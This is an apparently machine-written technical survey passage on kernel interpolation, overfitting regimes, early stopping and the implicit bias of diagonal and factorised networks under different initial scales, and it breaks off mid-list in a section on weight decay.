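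In any dimension, a kernel interpolator predicts a weighted sum of the labels, with weights b(x) = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹, and the noise adds σ²‖b(x)‖² to the expected squared error at x. For the straight segments, the only nonzero weights are 1 − t and t. Averaging the k nearest labels would give weights of 1/k and a noise contribution of σ²/k, which vanishes if k grows with n. At a training input, an interpolator must give weight 1 to that input's label and 0 to all the others, so it cannot average there. It could average everywhere else only if its weights changed abruptly near each training input.

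### Lower bounds in a fixed dimension

Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, proved that for many kernels the interpolation error hardly falls as n grows. Their theorem assumes that

- the i-th eigenvalue lies between two constant multiples of i^(−b), for some b > 1;
- for every s > 1/b, the sum Σᵢ λᵢˢ eᵢ(x)² stays below a fixed bound at almost every input x;
- the kernel is Hölder continuous, so that small changes in the inputs change it by at most a constant times some positive power of the distance;
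- the noise variance is at least σ² > 0 at almost every input.

The second assumption, the embedding condition, concerns the sum of the squared eigenfunctions at an input x, weighted by λᵢˢ. It requires this sum to be bounded at individual inputs whenever its average over x is finite. The eigenfunctions have mean square one, so the average is Σᵢ λᵢˢ, which is finite exactly when s > 1/b.

Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0 the expected squared error is at least

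c σ² n^(−ε)

with high probability over the training inputs, once n is large enough. Here c is an absolute constant. With ε = 0.01, ten times as much data lowers this bound by only about 2%.

The proof first discards the error in learning the target and keeps only the part due to noise. Adding a ridge penalty ρ can only reduce this part, so its value at any ρ is a lower bound for the interpolator. If ρ is not too small, the noise part is close to

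(σ²/n) Σᵢ λᵢ²/(λᵢ + ρ)².

Each term of the sum is close to 1 when λᵢ is well above ρ and close to 0 when it is well below. The sum is therefore roughly the number of eigenvalues above ρ, which is about ρ^(−1/b). Each corresponding eigenfunction adds σ²/n to the error.

Earlier work had justified this approximation only for ρ of at least order n^(−1/2). For b = 3/2, that gives a lower bound of order n^(−2/3), which is far too weak. Li, Zhang and Lin use the embedding condition to limit the influence of any single training input, which extends the approximation to penalties just above n^(−b). For penalties that small, the count is nearly n, and the noise part is nearly a constant times σ².

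The NTK satisfies both spectral assumptions when the inputs are uniformly distributed on the sphere. Its eigenvalues fall as k^(−d) with degree k, and there are about k^(d−1) harmonics up to degree k, so b = d/(d − 1). The squared harmonics of each degree sum to the same value at every point of the sphere, so the sum in the embedding condition equals its average everywhere. Li, Zhang and Lin conclude that the lower bound also holds for sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks that are initialised to output zero and trained for an unlimited time.

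They note that earlier proofs had not covered the NTK. Rakhlin and Zhai (2019) treated the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions, with noise of a fixed size and random sign. Buchholz (2022) treated kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space of order between d/2 and 3d/4, in any fixed dimension d. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022) assumed inputs on a regular grid and a periodic kernel that depends only on the difference between its inputs. The result for the Laplace kernel does not automatically carry over to the NTK, because the two kernels have different interpolators.

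A method is consistent if its error, excluding the noise in new labels, tends to zero as n grows. Li, Zhang and Lin remark that their theorem does not prove the interpolator inconsistent, because the sample size at which the bound takes effect depends on ε. For example, an error of σ²/log n would satisfy the theorem and still tend to zero, although halving it from its value at n = 1,000 would take a million samples.

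Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, did prove inconsistency for ReLU NTKs of any fixed depth with biases initialised at zero. They assume inputs in three or more dimensions, spread over a cap of the sphere with a density bounded above and away from zero. Their argument relies only on the Sobolev space that the kernel defines, so constant factors in the norm do not matter. It also covers learners that stop short of interpolation, provided that

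- the training error is below σ² by at least a fixed fraction;
- the RKHS norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolator.

Gradient flow started from zero satisfies the second condition at every time and for every ridge penalty. Stopping too late therefore makes the method inconsistent, even if it never fits the labels exactly.

The reasoning resembles the calculation for straight segments. A function whose training error is clearly below σ² must differ from the target by a constant amount at a constant fraction of the training inputs. Because its norm is limited, it cannot return to the target immediately, so it stays wrong over a volume of order 1/n around each of these inputs. The number of such inputs is of order n, so the total error does not shrink as n grows.

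Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, removes the continuity assumption from the theorem of Li, Zhang and Lin and extends it to norms that also measure roughness. These are the norms of the s-power spaces with 0 ≤ s < 1. For the NTK on the sphere and a target in the s-power space, the squared error in this norm is at least of order

σ² n^(sb − ε).

The squared error therefore grows without limit for every s > 0. In three dimensions, s = ½ corresponds to measuring about three quarters of a derivative, and the squared error grows nearly as n^(3/4). The interpolator's slopes become useless as estimates of the target's slopes, even where its values are tolerable.

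### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

An inconsistent method's remaining error can be small or large. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by their mean squared error on new noisy labels as n grows. No method can get this error below σ² on average.

| Overfitting | Limit of the test error | Example in kernel regression |
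|---|---|---|
| Benign | σ² | a fixed positive ridge penalty |
| Tempered | finite, but above σ² | Laplace kernel or ReLU NTK without a penalty |
| Catastrophic | infinite | Gaussian kernel without a penalty |

For classification, catastrophic overfitting means that the predictions become no better than random guesses.

To place a kernel in the table, Mallinar and colleagues use the approximate error formula based on learnabilities Lᵢ. With label noise, the test error becomes

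[n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²)] · [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² cᵢ² + σ²].

As n grows, the sum over the target's coefficients vanishes. If the eigenvalues are i^(−b), then Σ Lᵢ² approaches (1 − 1/b)n and the first factor approaches b. The error therefore approaches bσ², which exceeds the unavoidable σ² by (b − 1)σ².

For the NTK on the sphere in d dimensions, b − 1 = 1/(d − 1), so the excess is half the noise variance in three dimensions and about a ninth of it in ten. Eigenvalues that decay at least as fast as i^(−log i), which is faster than any power, give catastrophic overfitting. The NTK of a network with a very smooth activation may therefore overfit more harmfully than the ReLU NTK. Benign overfitting would require extremely slow decay, for example as 1/(i log² i), and Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel with such a spectrum in a fixed dimension.

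*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* works from the same error formula and gives a more general criterion.<br>

That 2023 paper compares k with the effective rank rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)/λₖ₊₁, which measures how much weight lies in the eigenvalues beyond the k-th. Overfitting is catastrophic exactly when k/rₖ tends to infinity. For eigenvalues i^(−b), this ratio tends to b − 1, which also appears in the excess error.

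These limits assume that the eigenfunctions are independent Gaussian variables, which can make the predicted values inaccurate. On the circle, for example, b = 2, so the formula predicts an excess of σ², whereas straight segments give 2σ²/3. The formula still correctly classifies the overfitting as tempered. In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) prove tempered and catastrophic overfitting for features with light (sub-Gaussian) tails. They also find that independence between the features is important for guaranteeing tempered overfitting, and warn against relying on the Gaussian approximation for real kernels.

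In simulations, Mallinar and colleagues fitted pure noise at random points on a sphere. As the number of points, n, grew, the Laplace kernel's error levelled off and the Gaussian kernel's error increased. In higher dimensions, the Gaussian kernel's error began to increase only at larger n.

In high dimensions, reaching the limit of large n also takes far too many samples to be practical. The eigenvalues of neighbouring degrees k and k + 1 differ by a factor of roughly ((k + 1)/k)^d, so they resemble a smooth power law only when k is well above d. In 100 dimensions there are more than 10⁵⁸ harmonics up to degree 100. The excess error of σ²/99 therefore does not apply to any feasible experiment with inputs spread evenly in 100 dimensions.

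### Stopping early or adding a penalty

The remedy is to stop before the network fits the noise. After training for a time t, gradient flow has fitted the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above about 1/t, of which there are about t^(1/b). Each adds about σ²/n of noise. If the target lies in the RKHS, the part not yet learned adds at most about ‖f*‖²/t. Up to constants, the error is therefore at most

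‖f*‖²/t + σ² t^(1/b)/n.

The two terms balance when t is of order n^(b/(b+1)), which gives an error of order n^(−b/(b+1)). Substituting b = d/(d − 1) for the NTK on the sphere gives

n^(−d/(2d−1)).

No method has a better worst-case rate over targets of bounded RKHS norm. In their 2024 review, Li and colleagues describe in full how the error depends on the stopping time t. The error follows the two-term pattern as long as t grows more slowly than n^b. Beyond that, it is at least nearly a constant times σ², as it is for the interpolator.

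For d = 3 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the best stopping time is about n^(0.6) ≈ 250. By then training has fitted about 40 eigenfunctions, so noise adds about 0.4% of σ² to the error. The interpolating regime begins only at times of order n^(1.5), or one million, where the approximate formula gives an excess error of half of σ².

A ridge penalty ρ of about 1/t gives the same rate. For a network in the kernel regime, this is equivalent to penalising the squared distance of the weights from their initial values. Ridge regression and early stopping can both achieve faster rates for targets smoother than the RKHS requires, but further smoothness stops improving the rate for ridge regression once the target lies in the 2-power space, while the rate for early stopping continues to improve. The best penalty or stopping time depends on the target's smoothness, which is usually unknown, but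 cross-validation can select a penalty that attains the optimal rate for kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space.

Benign overfitting is a weaker property than achieving this optimal rate. Mallinar and colleagues classify K(X, X) + δI as benign for any fixed δ > 0, which corresponds to ρ = δ/n. For the NTK on the sphere, the noise part of the error then falls only as n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving this part takes about 1,000 times as much data.

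The same pattern appears when a finite network trains on noisy labels. Mallinar and colleagues trained a ReLU network with layers of 500 units on inputs from a sphere in five dimensions. The target was the constant 1 and the noise had variance 1. At every sample size, the test error came close to the best possible value early in training, then rose once the training error fell below the noise variance. The final test error stayed above the best possible value as the sample size increased.

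### When the dimension grows with the sample size

Interpolation can be nearly harmless if the dimension d grows with n. Two random points on a sphere in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√d. The degree-k part of the kernel behaves roughly like the k-th power of the cosine. For d = 100 and k = 4, its value for two random inputs is about 10⁻⁴ times its value for two identical inputs.

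In the matrix K(X, X), the high-degree parts of the kernel therefore add up to nearly a multiple γ of the identity, provided n is not too large. In the row K(x, X) for a new input x, they nearly vanish. Writing K_low for the low-degree part of the kernel, the interpolator becomes

f(x) ≈ K_low(x, X)(K_low(X, X) + γI)⁻¹y.

This is ridge regression with a smoother kernel and an implicit penalty γ. The function still passes through every label, but it does so with narrow spikes at the training inputs, and a new input almost never falls on a spike.

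Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, prove this for linearised two-layer networks with only the first layer trained. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with logarithmic margins. If the number of trained weights exceeds n by a factor of a power of log n, the network's test error is close to that of ridge regression on polynomials of degree up to ℓ. They call the added ridge penalty "self-induced" because it comes from the high-degree components of the activation function.

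When n is well below d², the interpolator behaves like the linear model β·x that minimises

(1/d) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)² + γ‖β‖², with γ = Var[σ′(G)]/(E[σ′(G)])²,

where σ′ is the slope of the activation and G is a standard Gaussian variable. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is ¼, its mean is ½, and γ = 1. Substituting this value into the asymptotic formulas of Montanari and Zhong gives the following errors for a linear target.

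| n/d | Error from noise, as a share of σ² | Error from the target, as a share of its mean square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 45% |
| 2 | 21% | 21% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

The error from noise is at most about 21% of σ² in this regime, and beyond n = 2d it falls roughly as d/n. The last row applies only when d is well above 100, because n must remain far below d².

The improvement does not continue indefinitely. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2020), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, bound the error for n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) by a constant times

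d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1).

The first term comes from noise in the roughly d^ℓ polynomial coefficients that the interpolator estimates. The second grows as the number of samples becomes large enough to affect the coefficients of the next degree. Their sum is smallest at n = d^(ℓ+½), where it is of order d^(−½), and it rises to a constant near each whole power of d, so more data can make the interpolator worse. In simulations, the noise error peaked where the theory predicted.

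This theorem assumes inputs with independent coordinates and a target that is smooth relative to the kernel. It extends earlier work by Liang and Rakhlin, who studied n proportional to d and showed that interpolation can generalise when the data have a suitable low-dimensional structure. The bound also agrees with the results for fixed dimension. If d stays fixed while n grows, the bound repeatedly falls and rises but never drops below about d^(−½).

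Zhang and colleagues later determined the exact order of the error for smooth kernels on the sphere, as summarised by Li and colleagues. When n = d^g and g is not a whole number, interpolation achieves the best possible rate if the target is rough enough relative to the kernel. For smoother targets, it is consistent but converges more slowly than a fit with a well-chosen penalty. Interpolation is inconsistent if g is a whole number, or if the target has no smoothness beyond a finite mean square.

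### Adding spikes to the kernel

Haas and colleagues argue that the size of the interpolator's derivatives is decisive, and that high dimension is only one way to make them large. Adding a small, very narrow kernel to a smooth one has the same effect in a fixed dimension. If the narrow kernel has height c and its width is far below the spacing of the training inputs, it adds approximately cI to K(X, X) and almost nothing to K(x, X) at a new input x. The interpolator is then ridge regression with the smooth kernel, plus a spike at each training input that fits the remaining noise.

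Haas and colleagues prove that a suitable sequence of such kernels, whose spikes change with n, achieves benign overfitting at the optimal rate in any fixed dimension. This is consistent with their inconsistency theorem, which applies only to functions that are not too much rougher than the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator. Choosing the spike's height amounts to choosing a ridge penalty, so regularisation still has to be tuned.

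Haas and colleagues make the corresponding change to neural networks by adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the ReLU activation function, which puts a spike into the NTK. In their experiments on small, low-dimensional datasets, finite two-layer networks with this activation generalised well even when trained until they overfitted, without early stopping or a penalty. When the researchers transferred the trained weights to a network with plain ReLU units, the spikes in the learned function disappeared and the smooth estimate of the target remained.

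## How the bias changes as the initial scale shrinks

As the initial scale shrinks, a network leaves the kernel regime and training ends at a different interpolator. Woodworth and colleagues found a model in which one can compute this interpolator at every scale. It is linear in the input x but not in its weights u and v:

f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

Each coordinate is a copy of the two-weight model f = u² − v². All the weights start at α, so the output is initially zero and the tangent kernel is 8α² x·x′, a multiple of the ordinary inner product. The kernel interpolator is therefore the β with the smallest ℓ2 norm, √(Σᵢ βᵢ²), among all those that fit the labels.

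### The penalty at every scale

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let r = y − Xβ be the vector of training errors. Gradient flow on ½‖r‖² gives

duᵢ/dt = 2uᵢ(Xᵀr)ᵢ, dvᵢ/dt = −2vᵢ(Xᵀr)ᵢ.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size. If ν is four times the integral of r over the whole of training, uᵢ² ends at α² exp((Xᵀν)ᵢ) and vᵢ² at α² exp(−(Xᵀν)ᵢ). Their difference is

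βᵢ = 2α² sinh((Xᵀν)ᵢ), where sinh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/2.

If training reaches zero error, β also satisfies Xβ = y. Together, these two conditions make β the minimiser of a penalty. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, a convex function Q(β) is smallest, subject to Xβ = y, where its gradient equals Xᵀν for some vector ν. The formula for βᵢ gives (Xᵀν)ᵢ = arcsinh(βᵢ/(2α²)), so this must be the derivative of Q with respect to βᵢ. Integrating it gives

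Q_α(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4. At large α, Q_α is therefore approximately Σ βᵢ²/(4α²), and minimising it gives the kernel interpolator. For large |z|, q(z) is close to |z|(log|z| − 1), so at small α

Q_α(β) ≈ log(1/α²) Σᵢ |βᵢ| + Σᵢ |βᵢ|(log|βᵢ| − 1).

The first sum is the ℓ1 norm of β. It dominates as α goes to zero, but only because its coefficient grows logarithmically.

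If the only training input is (1, 2), with label 2, β must satisfy β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Of the solutions, (0.4, 0.8) has the smallest ℓ2 norm and (0, 1) has the smallest ℓ1 norm.

| α | β₁ | β₂ | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

Gradient flow on a linear model ends at the interpolating weights nearest the start, but on this model it does not. At α = 0.1, gradient flow reaches β = (0.10, 0.95), while the nearest interpolating weights give β = (0.03, 0.99), which is closer to the sparse solution. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that distance in weight space does not fully explain the bias.

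### Why no kernel has this bias

The ℓ1 norm is not an RKHS norm for any kernel because, like the norm that gives each ReLU unit norm 1, it violates the parallelogram law. For f = x₁ and g = x₂, the squared ℓ1 norms of f + g and f − g add up to 8, but a Hilbert space requires 4.

A kernel with a different norm also cannot always select the solutions with the smallest ℓ1 norm. A kernel interpolator is linear in the labels, so fitting the sum of two label vectors gives the sum of the two fits. Minimising the ℓ1 norm does not always give this result. Consider the training inputs (1, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0.8). The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is β = (1, 0, 0) for labels (1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 0) for labels (0, 1). Their sum, (1, 1, 0), fits the labels (1, 1) and has norm 2, but the solution with the smallest norm for those labels is (0, 0, 1.25), whose norm is 1.25.

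### How small the scale must be

A moderately large α is enough to reach the kernel solution. If the minimum-norm solution has length one, a bound by Woodworth and colleagues guarantees that α = 21 brings the squared ℓ2 norm within 1% of its minimum.

The sparse limit is much harder to reach. With 100 coordinates, Q_α matches a multiple of the ℓ1 norm to within 10% for every β only if α is below 0.001. Matching it to within 1% requires α below about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. In general, the necessary α is exponentially small in the inverse of the tolerance.

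These figures cover the worst β, and particular data can be easier. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, prove that, when the ℓ1 minimiser is unique, the distance of the trained β from it shrinks as

α^(2(1−ϱ)),

where ϱ is at least 0 and less than 1. To find ϱ, change β in a direction that leaves all the training outputs unchanged. The ℓ1 norm may fall on the coordinates that the sparse solution uses, but it must then rise by more on the others. The largest possible ratio of the fall to the rise is ϱ. In the example, lowering β₂ by 1 requires raising β₁ by 2, so ϱ = ½ and the error is proportional to α, as the last two rows of the table show.

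If the condition is instead β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 1.1, the sparse solution is still (0, 1), but ϱ is 0.91 and the error shrinks only as α^0.18. Reducing β₁ to 0.01 then requires an α of about 10⁻¹¹.

### Depth shortens the transition

Woodworth and colleagues also analyse deeper models with βᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ for D ≥ 3. Gradient flow from equal weights again approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm at large α and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm at small α. It is surprising that the small-α limit does not depend on depth, because explicitly penalising the squared weights would amount to penalising Σ |βᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparsity more strongly as D grows.

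Depth does change how quickly the sparse limit is reached. The solution becomes βᵢ = αᴰ h(zᵢ), where z = Xᵀν for a suitably rescaled ν and

h(z) = (1 − z)^(−D/(D−2)) − (1 + z)^(−D/(D−2)).

The function h goes to infinity at z = 1, whereas sinh is finite everywhere. At small α, a coordinate reaches ordinary size when its zᵢ comes close to 1. If zᵢ stays clearly below 1, h(zᵢ) is bounded and βᵢ is only of order αᴰ. At depth 2, the unwanted coordinates also grow exponentially and can stay close in size to the wanted ones.

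Matt and Stöger prove that the error is proportional to αᴰ for D ≥ 3, and that ϱ affects only the constant. Under the condition β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 1.1, β₁ falls to 0.01 at α ≈ 0.024 in a depth-3 model, compared with α ≈ 10⁻¹¹ in a depth-2 model.

A small initial scale also makes training slower, because the gradients vanish where all weights are zero. Escaping the neighbourhood of this point takes time of order log(1/α) at depth 2 and 1/α at depth 3. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest α that still generalises well.

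### Sparse regression

The choice of norm matters most when the target depends on few coordinates. Woodworth and colleagues draw inputs from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and label them using a target with r nonzero coefficients, plus slight noise. The ℓ1 solution generalises well from on the order of r log d samples, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of d.

For r = 10 and d = 10,000, r log d is about 92. The d coordinates have equal eigenvalues under the initial kernel, so the kernel interpolator recovers on average a fraction n/d of each coefficient. With n = 92 samples, that is less than 1%, even though the interpolator fits every label.

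Minimising the ℓ1 norm recovers every target with at most r nonzero coefficients from exact labels if the inputs satisfy the standard condition, called the null space property. This property requires that any nonzero change to β that leaves the training outputs unchanged has a smaller ℓ1 norm on every set of r coordinates than on the remaining ones. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) concludes that deep diagonal networks, which include these models, are implicitly biased towards sparse solutions under this condition.

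In simulations by Woodworth and colleagues, the largest initial scale α at which the model generalised well became extremely small as the number of samples approached the minimum needed for the ℓ1 solution to generalise. With slightly more samples, the model generalised well at a much larger α.

Label noise slows the approach to the sparse limit. Matt and Stöger simulated 60 samples in 300 dimensions with five nonzero true coefficients. The ℓ1 minimiser also had five nonzero coefficients without noise, but it had many more when it fit noisy labels exactly, which pushed ϱ close to 1. When the norm of the noise was 3% of the norm of the label vector, the depth-2 model did not match the ℓ1 minimiser's accuracy even at α² = 10⁻⁷. Models of depth 3 or more matched it at larger initial scales.

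### The relative sizes of the initial weights

Suppose the weights of coordinate i start at αsᵢ instead of α, where each sᵢ is a fixed positive number. Then α²sᵢ² replaces α² in the penalty for that coordinate. At large α the penalty is proportional to Σ βᵢ²/sᵢ², so it penalises coordinates with larger initial weights less. In the example β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, tripling the initial weights of the first coordinate moves the kernel solution from (0.40, 0.80) to (1.38, 0.31).

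At small α, the coefficient of |βᵢ| is log(1/α²) − log(sᵢ²). The second term does not grow as α shrinks, so the limit is the ordinary ℓ1 norm whatever the sᵢ are. But convergence is slow. At α = 0.01, the tripled weights give (0.09, 0.96) instead of (0.01, 0.995).

This independence requires the initial weights to shrink in fixed proportion. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) shows that when weights shrink at different rates, training minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm. For instance, if the first coordinate starts at 0.01 and the second at 0.01³, training on the same example ends near (2, 0). This solution is also sparse, but its ℓ1 norm is twice the minimum.

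At depth 3 or more, the relative sizes sᵢ of the initial weights affect the limit even if they stay fixed as α shrinks. A coordinate must grow from its tiny initial value before it can help fit the labels. At depth 2, its weight grows at a rate proportional to the weight itself, so growth takes about log(1/(αsᵢ)), and tripling sᵢ makes a negligible difference. At depth 3, the rate is proportional to the square of the weight, so growth takes about 1/(αsᵢ), and tripling sᵢ cuts the time to a third. The limiting penalty becomes Σ |βᵢ|/sᵢ, and the example with tripled weights ends at (2, 0) instead of (0, 1).

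Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove a general version for models in which each βᵢ is a product of three or more separate weights. Under mild conditions, the small-scale limit minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm, where the penalty factor for each coordinate is the time it would need to grow at unit speed. This factor can differ between positive and negative values of the same coordinate. The solution is still sparse, but the initial weights influence which coordinates it uses.

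An imbalance between layers can also keep training in the kernel regime when the initial output is tiny. Take the model f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Gradient flow conserves uᵢ² − vᵢ², and coordinate i contributes to the tangent kernel with the coefficient

uᵢ² + vᵢ² = √((uᵢ² − vᵢ²)² + 4βᵢ²).

If uᵢ and vᵢ both start at 0.1, this coefficient grows from 0.02 to 2 as βᵢ rises from 0.01 to 1. If they start at 10 and 0.001, βᵢ also starts at 0.01, but the coefficient rises only from 100 to 100.02 over the same range. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) treats the bias as depending on both scale and imbalance, and finds that extreme imbalance can preserve the kernel solution even at very small scales.

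### Width and scale in matrix factorisation

Width also affects the initial scale. In matrix factorisation, the model is a d × d matrix M = UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns, and each label is a known linear function of M. Woodworth and colleagues call k the width and draw the initial entries of U and V independently with variance α². Each entry of M is a sum of k random products that partly cancel, so its typical size is σ = α²√k.

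Under gradient flow, M changes at the rate

dM/dt = E VVᵀ + UUᵀE,

where the matrix E depends on the current errors. When k is much larger than d, UUᵀ and VVᵀ are both close to α²k times the identity, because their diagonal entries are sums of squares and do not cancel. The sensitivity of M to training is therefore of order α²k = σ√k, larger than M itself by a factor of √k. If σ√k is large, M can change by an amount of order one while UUᵀ and VVᵀ stay nearly constant. If σ√k is small, they must grow.

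*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) notes that, in terms of the individual weights, a width of k has the same effect as multiplying α by √k. With σ = 0.1 and k = 10,000, for example, σ√k is 10 even though the initial output is small.

Woodworth and colleagues prove the transition when the matrices that define the labels commute. As k goes to infinity and σ to zero, the solution minimises Q_μ applied to the spectrum of M, where μ² is half the limit of σ√k. For small μ this approaches the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which favours low-rank matrices. For large μ it approaches the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) derives a similar transition for commuting measurements. For certain linear convolutional networks, it also derives a transition between weighted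 ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the Fourier coefficients.

In matrix completion, each label is one entry of an unknown matrix, and the measurement matrices do not commute. Woodworth and colleagues tested this case on rank-one 10 × 10 matrices with 60 of the 100 entries observed. The behaviour changed near σ√k = 1. Well below this value, training nearly minimised the nuclear norm and recovered the missing entries. Well above it, the missing entries kept their initial values, because in the kernel regime fitting one entry hardly affects any other.

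The kernel solution therefore needs about d² observed entries. Minimising the nuclear norm recovers a matrix of rank r from about d^1.2 r entries, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and r = 1, that is roughly 4,000 entries instead of a million. But in 2020 it was still only a conjecture that the small-scale limit always minimises the nuclear norm. Zhao and colleagues recount that Li, Luo and Lyu later found evidence that training from very small weights behaves like a greedy search for a low-rank matrix.

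### Nonlinear networks

For nonlinear networks, no formula like Q_α covers all scales. Woodworth and colleagues trained ReLU networks of depths 2, 3 and 5, with 30 units per layer, on ten points from a circle, labelled by a three-unit teacher network. The tangent features hardly changed during training at large α but did change at smaller α, where the test error could be lower. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reports that transformers also reach qualitatively different solutions in the lazy and rich limits.

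*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu et al., 2026) connects the small-scale limit of smooth networks to the solvable models. It expands a layer around zero weights and shows that the leading term is quadratic in the weights for perceptrons, attention layers and several other architectures. Diagonal networks are a special case. In the cases it solves, the network learns components of the task one after another, with longer gaps between them when the initial weights are smaller.

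The expansion is accurate only while the weights are small, and it does not cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero. For a network with one smooth hidden layer and no biases, the leading term is linear in the input, so it describes how the network begins to learn a linear function but not how the network learns the nonlinear part of a target.

The most precise results for ReLU networks assume that the training inputs are orthogonal. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) proves that a network with one hidden layer, trained from infinitesimally small initial weights, reaches an interpolator whose weights have the smallest possible ℓ2 norm. The learned function then has the smallest variation norm, which corresponds to the norm ∫ |p| that allows a few units to do most of the fitting.

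Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* that this proof needs a width exponential in the number of examples, n. They show that a width of order log n is enough to come within a constant factor of the smallest norm, although networks far narrower than 2ⁿ units usually miss the exact minimum. In the small-scale limit, the hidden units become active one at a time. When they trained a network of six hidden units on 64 perpendicular inputs, the loss fell in sudden drops at the times their theory predicted.

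Random inputs in very high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study networks of one or two ReLU units on such data, training only the first layer. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and their dimension d is much larger than n², where n is the number of training examples, gradient descent ends at a distance of order √(n/d) from the minimum-norm solution.

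For general data, the bias may not correspond to minimising any penalty on the weights. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) proves that no nontrivial function of the weights describes which interpolator gradient flow selects, even for a single ReLU unit. An approximate description is still possible for a single unit, because its weights move at most twice the distance to the nearest interpolating weights. Town and colleagues still describe the bias of two-layer ReLU networks in regression as largely open.

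## How long training can leave the kernel solution

With squared loss and a large enough initial scale, a network stays close to its linearisation however long it trains, because the gradients vanish along with the errors. Logistic loss and weight decay keep the weights moving after the network has fitted its training examples. In those cases, the kernel solution describes the network only for a stage of training, which can be very long but eventually ends.

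### Logistic loss

For a label y of 1 or −1 and a network output f, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yf)), which is close to e^(−yf) when yf is large. The loss never reaches zero, so a network that classifies every training example correctly can still lower it by making its outputs larger. The weights therefore grow without bound, and only their direction can converge. For the linearised model, the limiting direction gives the maximum-margin classifier, which is the function of smallest RKHS norm with yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. This function is the classification counterpart of the NTK interpolator.

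The two-weight model f = u² − v² shows how the linearisation fails. For any loss, the product uv stays at its initial value α², so the tangent kernel is 4√(f² + 4α⁴). Under squared loss f stops at its label, but under logistic loss it keeps growing, and by the time it reaches 2α² the kernel has grown by 41%. The loss is then about e^(−2α²). For α = 10 this is 10⁻⁸⁷, and gradient flow takes a time of roughly 10⁸⁴ to reach it.

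In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Edward Moroshko and colleagues prove a general version for the diagonal models βᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ, using the loss e^(−yf). Suppose training stops at loss ε. If log(1/ε) grows more slowly than αᴰ as α increases, the classifier approaches the kernel solution, which maximises the ℓ2 margin. If log(1/ε) grows in proportion to αᴰ, the network leaves the kernel regime. The classifier then minimises the penalty that interpolates between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, provided the examples closest to the decision boundary stay the same. At still lower losses, under the same condition, it maximises the ℓ1 margin. Training a classifier to a lower loss therefore has much the same effect as starting from smaller weights in regression.

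Taking α to infinity before taking the training time to infinity gives the kernel solution, but any network with finite α leaves that solution if training continues indefinitely.

In simulations with three training points and D = 2, a network started at α = 100 began to leave the kernel solution only when the loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. Even at α = 1, getting close to the ℓ1 solution required a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Moroshko and colleagues could follow training this far only by dividing each gradient by the loss. They conclude that at realistic scales and losses the bias may match neither the kernel solution nor the ℓ1 solution.

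### Weight decay shrinks the scale

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which pulls each weight towards zero at a rate proportional to its size. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, determine how long the kernel solution survives this pull. Their theorem covers smooth homogeneous networks with zero initial output and linearly independent tangent features at the training inputs. The weights start at α times a fixed vector, and λ shrinks as a power of α. For squared loss and any constant c between 0 and 1, as α goes to infinity,

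- at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ, the prediction at every input approaches that of the minimum-norm interpolator for the initial tangent kernel;
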